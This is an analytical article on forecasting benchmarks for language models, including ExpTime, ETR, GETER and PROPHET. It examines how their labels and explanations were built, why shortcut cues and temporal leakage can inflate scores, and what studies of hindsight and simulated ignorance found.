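Yuan and colleagues made negative questions by replacing the relation in an event with an opposite. For example, ICEWS records that Africa hosted a visit by Rex Tillerson, then US secretary of state, on March 10, 2018. The negative question is whether Africa will withdraw its invitation to Tillerson on that day. Since the visit took place, the withdrawal almost certainly didn't, so the stored answer is no. The researchers wrote 546 opposites by hand for the 265 relations in their data. One opposite of "conduct strike or boycott" is "continue working cooperatively", so if the dockworkers of Arvenna had gone on strike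 on March 20, the negative question would be whether they will continue working cooperatively that day.

The logic holds for strikes and visits but is weaker for relations that don't exclude each other. The opposites of "accuse of war crimes" include "apologize" and "praise or endorse", and a large government can accuse and praise another on the same day through different officials. The procedure doesn't check whether the opposite event also happened.

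For a neutral question, Yuan and colleagues kept the document and replaced both entities with others that don't appear in its facts. The stored answer is "unsure", a label that depends only on the document. ChatGPT wrote the explanation here too, and was instructed to give an uncertain answer and, if the document was unrelated, to summarize the text and explain why.

### The size of ExpTime and the check by hand

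The finished dataset has just under 27,000 items:

| | Yes | No | Unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 11,703 | 8,705 | 5,360 | 25,768 |
| Test | 435 | 300 | 266 | 1,001 |

The test set began as a random sample of 1,200 explanations, which two doctoral students in computer science rated from 1 to 3 on correctness, completeness and fluency. A correctness rating of 1 means the prediction was wrong, 2 means the prediction was right but the reasoning was flawed, and 3 means both were right. Yuan and colleagues then removed items with a low rating on any of the three criteria. This left 1,001 items, so it seems they removed about one in six. The training items were not reviewed this way.

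They measured the students' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two students scored 0.98 for fluency, 0.74 for correctness and 0.66 for completeness. They agreed least on explanations for "no" answers, at 0.64 for correctness and 0.59 for completeness. These are respectable scores, but they measure only how similarly the students judged the explanations. Both students could also see the stored answer, so their ratings don't test whether they would have made the same forecast from the document alone.

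### How models did on ExpTime in 2023

Yuan and colleagues tested eight existing models and then trained four of their own, the TimeLlaMA series. These started as versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues continued their training on ExpTime's own training items, a process known as fine-tuning. The results belong to the history of the subject now. The scores are F1 for each label, and the overall score weights each label by its number of questions:

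| Model | Yes | No | Unsure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 54.7 | 30.5 | 39.8 | 43.5 |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 62.7 | 19.8 | 22.0 | 39.1 |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 52.5 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 40.7 |
| Llama2-7b-chat, fine-tuned | 95.2 | 76.1 | 71.2 | 83.1 |
| Llama2-13b-chat, fine-tuned | 97.9 | 83.4 | 78.5 | 88.4 |

ChatGPT did best among the models without fine-tuning, but it got only 41.6% of the questions right, less than the 43.5% it would have got by always answering yes. It answered yes too rarely. It did so for fewer than 190 of the 1,001 questions, and about 91% of those answers were correct, but it missed most of the 435 events that happened. The Venizelos example suggests one reason, which is that ChatGPT looked for the event in the document and didn't find it. Llama2-7b-chat, by contrast, answered yes to nearly three quarters of the questions.

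Fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled its overall score. Its weakest label was "unsure", with a precision of 98.7% and a recall of 55.6%. These figures and those for the other labels imply that the model answered "unsure" 150 times and was right 148 times. They also imply that it missed 118 neutral questions, answering "no" to at least 117 of them.

Those "no" answers count as errors, but they aren't unreasonable forecasts. If a document contains nothing about two countries, the chance that one of them will do a particular thing to the other on a particular day is usually small, so a forecaster scored on outcomes would do well to answer no.

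### Scoring an explanation by its overlap with a reference

Yuan and colleagues scored the explanations automatically by measuring how similar each one was to the reference explanation. They used three standard measures, which researchers usually report on a scale of 0 to 100.

- **BLEU** comes from machine translation. It counts how many of the words in the model's text also appear in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty for texts that are too short.
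- **ROUGE** comes from the evaluation of summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 shared pairs of words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.
- **BERTScore** uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It matches each word to the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, so a synonym can earn credit.

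Suppose the reference explanation for Arvenna is "The union will strike because members voted for it." One model writes "The union will not strike because members voted for it." Another writes "Expect a walkout, since dockers backed one by a landslide."

The first answer makes the opposite forecast, and its reasoning no longer makes sense. Nine of its ten words are in the reference, as are seven of its nine pairs, five of its eight triples and three of its seven sequences of four, so its BLEU score is 66. Its ROUGE-L score, in the common version that combines precision and recall, is 95. The second answer makes the right forecast for the right reason but scores 0 on both metrics because it shares no words with the reference. BERTScore should score the second answer higher than BLEU and ROUGE-L do. It is unlikely to penalize the first answer much, since adding "not" leaves almost every other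 word with a close match.

All three measure similarity to a single reference text, so they measure quality only if that reference is good and other good explanations would resemble it. The Obama example casts doubt on both conditions.

On ExpTime, the fine-tuned models were well ahead. ChatGPT scored 31.1 on BLEU and 83.7 on BERTScore, while the fine-tuned Llama2-13b-chat scored 46.3 and 89.7. The six-point gap in BERTScore is larger than it looks, because scores fall in a narrow range in practice. Even the weakest model in the comparison, an older model called BART, scored 74.9.

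The October 2023 preprint by Yuan and colleagues reports a BLEU gain of 35.1 points for the fine-tuned Llama2-7b-chat, from 26.8 to 61.9, but this figure needs correcting. The preprint also lists the four n-gram precisions that BLEU combines, which are 78.3, 52.4, 40.2 and 32.6. Their geometric mean is about 48.2, which matches the figure in the neighboring ROUGE-1 column. The other fine-tuned 7B model shows the same pattern, so the two columns look swapped for both models. If so, the gain is about 21 points, which is still large.

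Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama2-7b on smaller shares of the training data. With 10% of it, about 2,600 items, the model's explanations scored about as well on ROUGE and BERTScore as with 75% or all of it. The researchers conclude that a small amount of good data can greatly improve a model's temporal reasoning. The scores could also reflect the format of the published reference explanations, which follow a similar pattern, with the answer first, then a phrase about the information in the document, then numbered reasons and a closing restatement. A model might need few examples to learn this pattern, and using it would raise its scores on both measures because they compare its text with the references.

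Human ratings give some support to the stronger claim. The annotators rated 50 explanations from each of four models on the same three scales, and the fine-tuned 7B model scored highest on all of them. All four models wrote fluently, so they differed mainly in correctness and completeness. But any wrong prediction gets a 1 for correctness, however well argued, and the fine-tuned model made far fewer wrong predictions. Part of its lead in the explanation ratings therefore comes from its more accurate predictions. The completeness ratings don't have that problem, but the annotators agreed on them much less, with kappas between 0.41 and 0.54. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the annotators' reliance on their own logic and knowledge of the subject.

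### What ETR changed

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explainable Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built ETR in a similar way but made it larger, with 61,128 training items and 9,359 test items. Their definition of the task also includes predicting a probability, but a model answers yes, no or unsure and then explains its answer.

ETR draws on five databases. Three are the same ICEWS extracts. The other two are GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, which dates events to the nearest 15 minutes, and WIKI, which contains Wikidata facts dated by year. Jiang and colleagues wanted this range of time scales because ExpTime has only daily events. They also required every training event to come before every test event, whereas Yuan and colleagues drew test items at random from the same pool as the training items.

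For a question about two entities, ETR's software searches a window before the event date for facts that link them directly or through one other entity. It doesn't use TLogic or TimeTraveler. In the published ICEWS examples, the window is about 30 days. The tested model receives these facts as a list in the database's wording, not as a paragraph written by ChatGPT. One question is whether the Australian police will "engage in material cooperation" with Australian citizens on November 16, 2014. The list has dozens of entries, most of them hostile, such as arrests on November 12, 13 and 14. A few are cooperative, including an intent to negotiate and a release of prisoners on November 14.

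OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations. Its prompt contained the event, the right answer and the list of facts, along with instructions to make the prediction and the reasoning agree and to add reasoning steps if necessary. ETR has no step like the one in ExpTime where ChatGPT first judged whether the template was correct. The stored answer to the Australian question is yes, and GPT-4o argued that the arrests, appeals and releases suggest "a complex relationship that could lead to material cooperation".

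The other two labels also work differently:

- **Negative questions** keep the subject and the relation but change the object. "China will host a visit by Obama" might become a visit by some other leader. Jiang and colleagues check that the altered fact isn't in the graph, then search for facts that link China to the new person. A model can't rule out the event just because the two have no history.
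- **Neutral questions** keep both entities but change the relation. A language-inference model, which judges whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither, picks a relation that does neither. "Sign a formal agreement" might replace "host a visit". The altered fact must again be absent from the graph, and the list of supporting facts stays the same as for the original event.

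Checking negatives against the graph improves on ExpTime's approach, although an event can happen without entering the database. The neutral questions are harder to defend. In ExpTime, "unsure" meant that the document was about something else. In ETR, the model gets the same facts as for a "yes" question and has to determine that they don't support this particular event. But according to the graph, the events in neutral and negative questions both didn't happen, so ETR marks a forecaster wrong for answering "no" to a neutral question even though that answer predicts the outcome correctly.

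The reuse of facts also shows how flexible the reference explanations are. GPT-4o had to use the same list to explain why one event is plausible and, in a separate text, why a different event is uncertain. With a list as varied as the Australian one, it could probably have supported either conclusion.

To check quality, three volunteers each rated 200 random examples from 1 to 3. Their average scores were between 2.74 and 2.86 for the explanation text, and between 2.78 and 2.89 for the consistency of the question, facts and explanation. These scores are good evidence that the texts are coherent, as expected given that the prompt asked GPT-4o for coherence.

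### How GETER adds the graph to the text

Jiang and colleagues also built GETER, a three-part forecasting method based on the idea that a list of facts leaves out useful information about the rest of the graph.

First, a graph neural network called RE-GCN learns a vector of 512 numbers for every entity and relation in the graph. Each entity's vector includes information from the entities it is linked to, so countries with similar partners and recent histories should end up with similar vectors.

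Second, GETER compresses the question and its supporting facts into a single vector. It joins the vectors for the subject, relation and object of each fact end to end, and does the same for the event in question. It then averages all of these:

*S* = *W* · (sum over the facts + event in question) / (number of facts + 1)

The matrix *W*, which GETER learns in training, converts the average into a vector the same size as the language model's word vectors. GETER puts this vector, which Jiang and colleagues call a soft graph token, in front of the text as if it were an extra word.

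Third, they fine-tune the language model to write the reference explanation from this token and the text. They use LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

The token isn't text, but it can change the forecast. The model learns to write explanations that cite only the listed events, so they don't show what the graph contributed to the forecast.

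### How models did on ETR

Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three small open models. The table shows overall F1 for GPT-4o and one of the small models, Mistral 7B, in several versions. It also includes SiMFy, a method that uses only the graph and can't write explanations.

| System | ICEWS14 | ICEWS05-15 | ICEWS18 | GDELT | WIKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 40.6 | 42.1 | 36.8 | 47.5 |
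| Mistral | 29.3 | 32.0 | 25.4 | 21.6 | 50.4 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned without the facts | 66.8 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 47.8 | 82.2 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 71.2 | 76.1 | 68.2 | 65.1 | 87.7 |
| Mistral with GETER | 79.1 | 81.8 | 79.4 | 72.0 | 96.8 |
| SiMFy | 63.9 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 79.4 |

GETER was the most accurate on all five databases, scoring about twice as high as GPT-4o on each. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by 6 to 11 points, so the graph token seems to help. The comparison with GPT-4o is less informative because GPT-4o had no training on how ETR assigns its labels. On ICEWS14, GPT-4o recognized only 39 of the 700 negative questions.

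The most surprising result is in the third row, where Mistral received no past events in either training or the test and still scored 66.8 on ICEWS14. Adding past events raised that score by only 4.4 points, compared with 17 points on GDELT and 14 on ICEWS05-15. Even without past events, the fine-tuned model beat every model that had them but was not fine-tuned, by more than 30 points on WIKI and more than 10 on every other database.

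The order of the facts had little effect on GETER's score on ICEWS14. Jiang and colleagues found that the score fell from 79.1 to 77.6 with the facts in random order and rose from 79.1 to 80.7 with the newest facts first. The model may be able to work out the sequence from the date attached to each fact, or it may make little use of the sequence.

For the explanations, Jiang and colleagues used BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, plus METEOR, an overlap measure that also accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word. These are the results on ICEWS14:

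| System | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.9 | 41.0 | 37.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral | 9.2 | 28.4 | 25.7 | 71.6 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned without the facts | 28.0 | 39.8 | 45.7 | 80.3 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 38.8 | 50.8 | 52.6 | 84.0 |
| Mistral with GETER | 40.2 | 51.8 | 54.9 | 84.7 |

GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations using the right answers and a template. When it had to answer the questions without them, its explanations were not especially close to the references. The fine-tuned Mistral that was never given the events came closer on three of the four measures, although GPT-4o had the full list of facts. Some of Mistral's advantage must be style, since fine-tuning teaches a model how the references are worded, and some may come from giving the right label more often.

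GETER's explanations scored only 1.4 points higher on BLEU and 0.6 higher on BERTScore than those of the ordinary fine-tuned model, even though its forecasts on the same questions improved by almost 8 points of F1. For example, the two models' explanations for the Australian question described the arrests, the use of force and the signs of negotiation in much the same language, but the fine-tuned Mistral's concluded that cooperation was unlikely and GETER's that it was likely.

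## What a high score on these benchmarks shows

The best fine-tuned Llama 2 model gets an F1 of 88.4 on ExpTime, and its explanations are much closer to the reference explanations than ChatGPT's are. These results show that the model can forecast events and explain its forecasts only if four conditions hold: the label stands for a forecast, the model couldn't have found the label some other way, the document stops before the event, and resemblance to the reference is a sign of good reasoning. Each condition has problems, some more serious than others.

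### Labels in place of probabilities

Jiang and colleagues define the task as estimating the probability of an event and then using it to choose between yes, no and unsure. They give no cut-offs, and it's hard to see how any could work. "Unsure" would naturally sit in the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. But a forecaster who reads the Arvenna text and gives the strike a probability of 0.5 has plenty of relevant evidence, some for a strike and some against, and ExpTime has no label for that case.

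ExpTime uses "unsure" only for questions whose documents are irrelevant, and the right probability for such a question is usually close to zero. The 2014 extract of ICEWS has 6,869 entities, 230 relations and about 90,700 facts. For two entities, a relation and a day picked at random, the chance that the database records the event is about 2 in 100 million. Prominent countries deal with each other far more often than that, but most "unsure" questions should still get probabilities near zero, as should the "no" questions, so a probability cut-off can't separate the two.

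The scores therefore don't test calibration, and asking for a probability as well would only partly fix this. In ExpTime's test set, 435 of the 1,001 events happened, a share that depends on how the researchers mixed the three kinds of question. A model calibrated to that mixture would give probabilities that match how often ExpTime's answer is yes, which is far more often than such events occur on a given day.

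### Labels that the question gives away

Some of the opposites that Yuan and Huang wrote for ExpTime's negative questions are odd things to ask about, such as "guarantee no repression", "display no sympathy" and "does not visit". ICEWS records what people did, so a question about whether someone "does not visit" is almost certainly one of the altered ones. The neutral questions are recognizable for a different reason, which is that neither entity appears in the facts behind the document.

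A short program could use both cues:

1. If neither entity's name is in the document, answer "unsure".
2. Otherwise, if the relation is one of the 546 handwritten opposites, answer "no".
3. Otherwise, answer "yes".

This program should get nearly every question right without forecasting anything. It would fail only where ChatGPT reworded a name in the document or where a handwritten opposite, such as "praise or endorse", is also a relation that ICEWS uses.

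Whether the fine-tuned models learned something like this is harder to tell. For the model that started from the plain 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the published precision and recall are consistent with only one set of answers:

| Stored answer | Model said yes | Model said no | Model said unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (435) | 435 | 0 | 0 |
| No (300) | 25 | 274 | 1 |
| Unsure (266) | 0 | 97 | 169 |

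The result in the first row is too good to come from forecasting alone. The model answered yes for all 435 events that happened, although each question names a particular day and the document covers little more than a week of news. Some of the events may have been unusually predictable, because the researchers kept the reasoning paths to which their two forecasting programs assigned the most confidence. Even so, a perfect record on these events suggests that the model also used cues from how the questions were made.

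In the last row, the model never answered yes to the neutral questions, which suggests that it used cues beyond the wording of the relation. These questions keep an ordinary ICEWS relation, so a model that relied only on the wording would have answered yes. The model must have responded to the absence of the names from the document or to the unlikely pairing of the two entities.

How the researchers split the data may also have raised the scores. They made each negative question from a positive one and kept the same document. If they drew the test sample item by item, as their description suggests, about 96% of the negative test questions were made from positive questions in the training data. A model that learned in training that Africa would host Rex Tillerson on March 10, 2018 doesn't need to forecast whether Africa will withdraw the invitation. ETR avoids this problem because all its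 training events come before its test events.

Researchers could measure the effect of these cues with a few controls:

- **Question only.** They remove the document from both training and testing. A high score would mean that the question is enough to find the label.
- **The wrong document.** They give each question a document about something unrelated. On ExpTime the right answer then becomes "unsure" every time, so a model that still says yes isn't relying on the document.
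- **Shuffled events.** They put the events in random order and also mix up the dates. If the score stays the same, the model isn't using the sequence.

Yuan and Huang report none of these controls for ExpTime, and no outside group appears to have published one. Jiang and colleagues ran the first control on ETR by fine-tuning Mistral without the facts. That model kept 90% of the ordinary fine-tuned model's gain over random guessing (a score of about 33) on WIKI, 88% on ICEWS14, 83% on ICEWS18, 67% on ICEWS05-15 and 45% on GDELT. So the past events contributed less than a fifth of the gain on three of the five databases. Jiang and colleagues also tested GETER with the facts in random order, but each fact kept its date, so this isn't the third control.

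These results also have a harmless interpretation. ChatGPT treated the Venizelos question as reading comprehension, and a model can improve a great deal just by learning that the task is to forecast and what "unsure" means. Fine-tuning may also teach real patterns, such as that visits often follow a stated intent to meet, or that police arrest citizens more often than they cooperate with them. A forecaster who uses such patterns without a document is relying on base rates, which is a legitimate part of forecasting.

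In Yuan and Huang's tests, Llama 2 predicted better after fine-tuning on 75% of the training items than on all of them. This is weak evidence that it was learning an answer format or a few cues, which would take much less data than learning how hundreds of kinds of event lead to one another. If it were gradually learning those relationships, more examples should have kept helping. The cues in ExpTime are so strong that it's safer to assume they explain a large part of the score until someone runs the controls.

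### Does the document stop before the event?

In the October 2023 preprint, the rule for collecting ExpTime's context facts appears to be backwards. A fact qualifies if it involves either entity in the question and its date *t* satisfies

*tᵢ* < *t* < *tⱼ*

where *tᵢ* is the date of the event in question and *tⱼ* marks the end of a set period. Read literally, this collects facts from after the event. For a strike at Arvenna on March 20, the document could include a report from March 22 that the dockworkers had gone back to work.

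This is probably a notation error. In an appendix, Yuan and Huang describe collecting events from the week before Obama's visit. Both documents they print also end before the visits they ask about, three days before Obama's and two days before Venizelos's.

The answer could also have entered the document through the facts on the reasoning path, which the researchers added to it. The path they print for Obama ends with the visit itself, but in that example they seem to have left the last step out of both the document and the template. ChatGPT's results are also evidence against a widespread leak. It tended to look for the event in the document, yet it missed 61% of the events that happened. If most documents had contained the event, it should have found many more.

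Neither argument rules out a leak in some of the documents. The dataset is public, so anyone could find out by comparing the latest date in each document with the date in the question. That check should also cover the question dates, because the printed Obama question is about November 9, a day before the visit recorded in the database.

ETR's window clearly ends before the event, but GDELT's 15-minute steps still leave some risk. If several news outlets report the same event over an hour, an early report could end up among the "past" facts for a question about a later report.

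### Resemblance to a single explanation

Each reference explanation is one of many ways to support a known answer, so the worse of two explanations can overlap with it more. Suppose the dockworkers of Arvenna did strike on March 20, and the reference explanation follows ExpTime's usual pattern. Here are two other explanations that give the correct answer, with their ROUGE-1 scores (the version that combines precision and recall).

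| Explanation | Text | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Yes. Based on the information provided by the document, it is plausible that the union will strike on March 20. The union voted for a strike on March 7. Therefore it is plausible that the union will strike on March 20. | 100 |
| Poor | Yes. Based on the information provided by the document, it is plausible that the union will strike on March 20. The union elected a new treasurer on March 7. Therefore it is plausible that the union will strike on March 20. | 93 |
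| Sound | Yes. The union refused an offer of 3 percent on March 3, and six hours of mediated talks on March 12 ended without a deal. | 24 |

The poor explanation gives only one reason, which is invented and irrelevant, but it scores 93 because 38 of its 41 words match the reference. The sound explanation gives two relevant facts from the document but shares only eight words with the reference, mostly words like "the" and "on".

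ExpTime's reference explanations for "no" answers are especially hard to match, even with good reasoning. Their template keeps the reasoning path from the positive question and ends with the claim that the original event is plausible. For example, the expected reason why Africa won't withdraw its invitation to Tillerson is that Africa will host him. A model might reasonably point out that governments rarely withdraw invitations, but it would get little credit.

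Human raters avoid the problem of word overlap, but the two annotators in Yuan and Huang's study saw the correct answer and the reference explanation when they rated a model's explanation. An explanation that reasoned differently from the reference may therefore have looked incomplete to them.

### Skills that the scores do reflect

The benchmarks still measure some useful things. On GDELT, the past events clearly helped the fine-tuned Mistral, so it must have used them in some way. Using dated facts is a narrower skill than forecasting, but a forecaster who works from documents needs it.

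ExpTime is also a reasonable test of whether a model notices that a document is irrelevant. When ChatGPT answered "unsure", it was right only 31% of the time. The fine-tuned model in the table above was right 169 of the 170 times it gave that answer, though it missed another 97 neutral questions. The third skill is writing a fluent justification in a set format.

### Can anyone infer the answer from the news?

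Even with perfect labels and dates, a document may not contain enough information to predict the outcome. A wrong answer is then little evidence about the model's reasoning. Tao, Bai and colleagues (2025) try to remove such questions in *PROPHET*. They took questions from Polymarket that resolved in January 2025 and collected an average of about 560 news articles for each. A language model rated every article's relevance from 1 to 6, and they discarded the irrelevant articles and those that revealed the answer.

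They then scored each article with a measure called causal intervened likelihood, or CIL. It asks how much more likely the correct answer would be if the event in the article happened than if it didn't:

CIL = P(correct answer | do(event happens)) − P(correct answer | do(event doesn't happen))

The word "do" comes from causal inference and means that someone forces the event to happen or not to happen, while everything before it stays as it was. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means the event supports the answer that turned out to be right.

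Nobody can rerun history to measure these probabilities, so Tao and colleagues make two assumptions. A later event can't cause an earlier one, and an event can directly affect only what happens within a certain number of days. They can then work out the effect from ordinary probabilities in three steps:

1. List the possible combinations of other events in the days before the article's event, with each one either happening or not.
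2. For each combination, estimate how likely it was, and how likely the correct answer is given that combination and the article's event.
3. Multiply the two numbers and add up the results. Do the same for the case where the article's event doesn't happen, and subtract.

Suppose the strike at Arvenna did happen, the article is about the strike vote, and the only earlier event is the rejection of the pay offer. The rejection had a probability of 0.6, and these invented numbers give the probability of a strike in each case:

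| | Offer rejected (0.6) | Offer not rejected (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for a strike | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| No vote for a strike | 0.1 | 0 |

With the vote, the probability of a strike is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. Without it, the probability is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The CIL is therefore 0.32. Simply comparing cases with and without a vote would give a larger difference, because members who reject an offer are more likely to vote for a strike. If they do so 80% of the time after a rejection and 5% of the time otherwise, the difference is 0.46. Part of that is the effect of the rejection, which CIL removes.

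Ten earlier events already produce 1,024 combinations, so Tao and colleagues first use a language model to merge similar articles into summaries. A language model also estimates all the probabilities. A question passes if at least one of its articles has a CIL above 0.7. Of the 655 questions, 612 passed.

The test of the measure compared a model's forecasts when it had the 20 articles with the highest CIL for each question with its forecasts when it had no articles. The articles improved the Brier score by 0.084 on the questions that passed and by 0.018 on the 43 that didn't. The 0.084 improvement is large, but the test is circular because CIL depends on the correct answer, so the 20 articles are the ones that best support what happened. Articles chosen this way would move most readers toward the correct answer even if the rest of the news pointed the other way. ExpTime's reference explanations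 have much the same weakness.

The significance tests add little. Tao and colleagues asked each question ten times and treated the answers as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. They also tested whether the improvement was above 0.077 for one group and below 0.027 for the other. Both thresholds are close to the averages they found, and they don't explain why they chose them.

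The threshold of 0.7 is also weaker than it looks, because a question passes if a single article scores above it. The typical CIL is close to zero, but a question with 560 articles has 560 chances for a bad estimate. If one article in 200 scored above 0.7 by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, 94% of questions would pass on errors alone. The actual pass rate was 93%, so it isn't evidence that the questions can be answered, though this doesn't prove that the scores are noise. By comparison, the human check in *ForecastQA* removed 31% of the questions.

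Another problem is that the causal argument works only if every event that influenced both the article's event and the outcome is in the news collection, and many important events, such as private negotiations, never are. The description of the method is also inconsistent. In the main text, QwQ-32B estimates the probabilities with a 30-day window, but in the appendix GPT-4o mini does so with a three-day window. One example question, about whether the crypto market would be worth $4 trillion on January 20, 2025, has the answer "Yes" in one figure and "No" in another. For a yes-or-no question, changing the stored answer reverses the sign of every CIL, so the articles rated most supportive would be rated least supportive.

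Letting models find their own articles without knowing the answer is a fairer test of whether the news is enough. Tao and colleagues did this with several models from 2024 and 2025. When a search program simply added 10 or 20 articles to the question, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 did worse, whichever program the researchers used. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.186 without articles and between 0.180 and 0.197 with them. The researchers blame redundant and irrelevant articles. It's also possible that nobody could answer many of the questions from the news without already knowing what happened.

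Results were mixed when the models could search for themselves. GPT-4.1 improved the most, from 0.216 to 0.184, but it averaged only 0.18 search steps per question with that setup, so the articles can hardly explain the whole gain. Doubao 1.5 got worse by 0.043 with the same search program. Doubao's score without articles differs between the two experiments, at 0.220 and 0.202, which suggests that differences of one or two hundredths may be mostly due to chance.

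## Telling a forecast from a memory

A retrospective test measures forecasting only if the forecaster doesn't already know what happened. In 2024 several reports put language models close to the level of superforecasters. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of that optimism to leakage. Some tests used events from before the models' knowledge cutoffs, and others let the models find articles written after the questions had resolved.

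### Outcomes in the training data

Answers leak most directly through the training text. All the ICEWS events in ExpTime and ETR date from 2005 to 2018, before the knowledge cutoff of every current model, so a model that correctly predicts Obama's 2014 visit to China may be recalling it. But a model won't necessarily recall an event that predates its cutoff. ChatGPT missed most of the events in ExpTime's test set that did happen, and many ICEWS records are probably too obscure for a model to recall individually.

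A model can also benefit from hindsight without remembering the event itself. In an example from *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a model that has read the commentary of 2021 and 2022 doesn't need to infer from a 2021 statement by the US Federal Reserve that inflation is about to rise. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) points to even looser associations, such as the one between "Enron" and "bankrupt".

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, work out how much a partial memory is worth. They assume that it moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from the honest forecast to the outcome:

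forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

If a model gives weight *w* to its memory of the outcome and the rest to an honest forecast, its error is multiplied by 1 − *w* and its Brier penalty by (1 − *w*)². Suppose an honest forecaster gives the strike at Arvenna a probability of 0.3, and the strike happens. A model with *w* = 0.5 forecasts 0.65, which could be mistaken for good judgment. Its penalty is 0.12 instead of 0.49, so giving memory half the weight removes three quarters of the penalty.

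To test this, they trained two copies of a Qwen model on news-style documents about 988 questions, but only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. A single document with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. Leakage distorted the scores most on the hardest questions. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and only 0.010 on the easiest fifth.

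A model may have information from after its stated cutoff. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff is October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year. It did not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the right date and place, November 15 in San Francisco. They can't confirm a leak, because in October newspapers had discussed a possible meeting, and the answer may have been a guess. Developers can also add later facts through the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned the US presidential inauguration of January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

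### Search results from after the event

A model that searches the web during a retrospective test should find only what was public on the forecast date. Search engines' date limits are unreliable because websites update old pages without changing the date, sidebars and comments show current news, and the search engine may have no record of when a page first appeared. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic bomb survivors, limiting results to January to September 2024. One result was dated January 14 but mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

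Search results can leak information about later events even when the pages are correctly dated, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works. A forecaster who sees such results can guess that something important will happen in Wuhan or on January 6. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect, but can't prove, that later events caused these rankings.

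Filtering out leaky pages creates its own bias. Suppose a newspaper reports in March that a deal is close, then updates the page in April to say that the talks collapsed. Filtering out the page also removes the misleading report that a forecaster would have read in March, which makes the question easier than it was at the time.

### Questions that give away their answers

The choice of questions can reveal outcomes even to a forecaster with no memory and no search. Paleka and colleagues compare this to being asked by a visitor from 2035 whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that it was no.

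Real datasets contain the same flaw. A question written in 2021 might ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a 2025 test includes the question as resolved, the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. In the PROPHET questions they examined, all of which had resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%. They propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

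Questions written from later news articles have a different problem. News covers what happened, so the wording of a question can give away its answer. One such question asks whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. To measure such cues, Paleka and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the questions alone. On four-option questions from one news-based dataset, it reached up to 80% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it got only 55% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. ExpTime still lacks this question-only control, and its "yes" questions also start from events that someone recorded afterwards.

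### Asking a model to forget

If a model could ignore what it learned after a given date, old events would be usable again. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind the Polymarket study described earlier) tests whether instructing a model to do this works. It compares simulated ignorance, where a model may know the outcome but is told not to use it, with true ignorance, where the event happened after the model's training.

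The researchers gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 resolved before every model's cutoff, so all nine may have seen the answers. The other 276 resolved after every model's cutoff, so none should have. The researchers asked each question with four prompts, which varied in whether they told the model to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, and whether they asked for a direct answer or for step-by-step reasoning first. They ran each prompt three times and averaged the forecasts.

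If the instruction fully worked, the models would do equally well on both groups of questions. It closed 48% of the gap in Brier score overall. It closed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage. Most ICEWS events are also political, so the instruction is a poor remedy for ExpTime.

Here are the gaps that remained with the instruction in place:

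| | Three reasoning models | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 0.097 | 0.067 |

Having the models write out their reasoning didn't help. It slightly widened the gap when they were given the instruction. Without the instruction, it narrowed the gap, but partly because the models did worse on the earlier questions.

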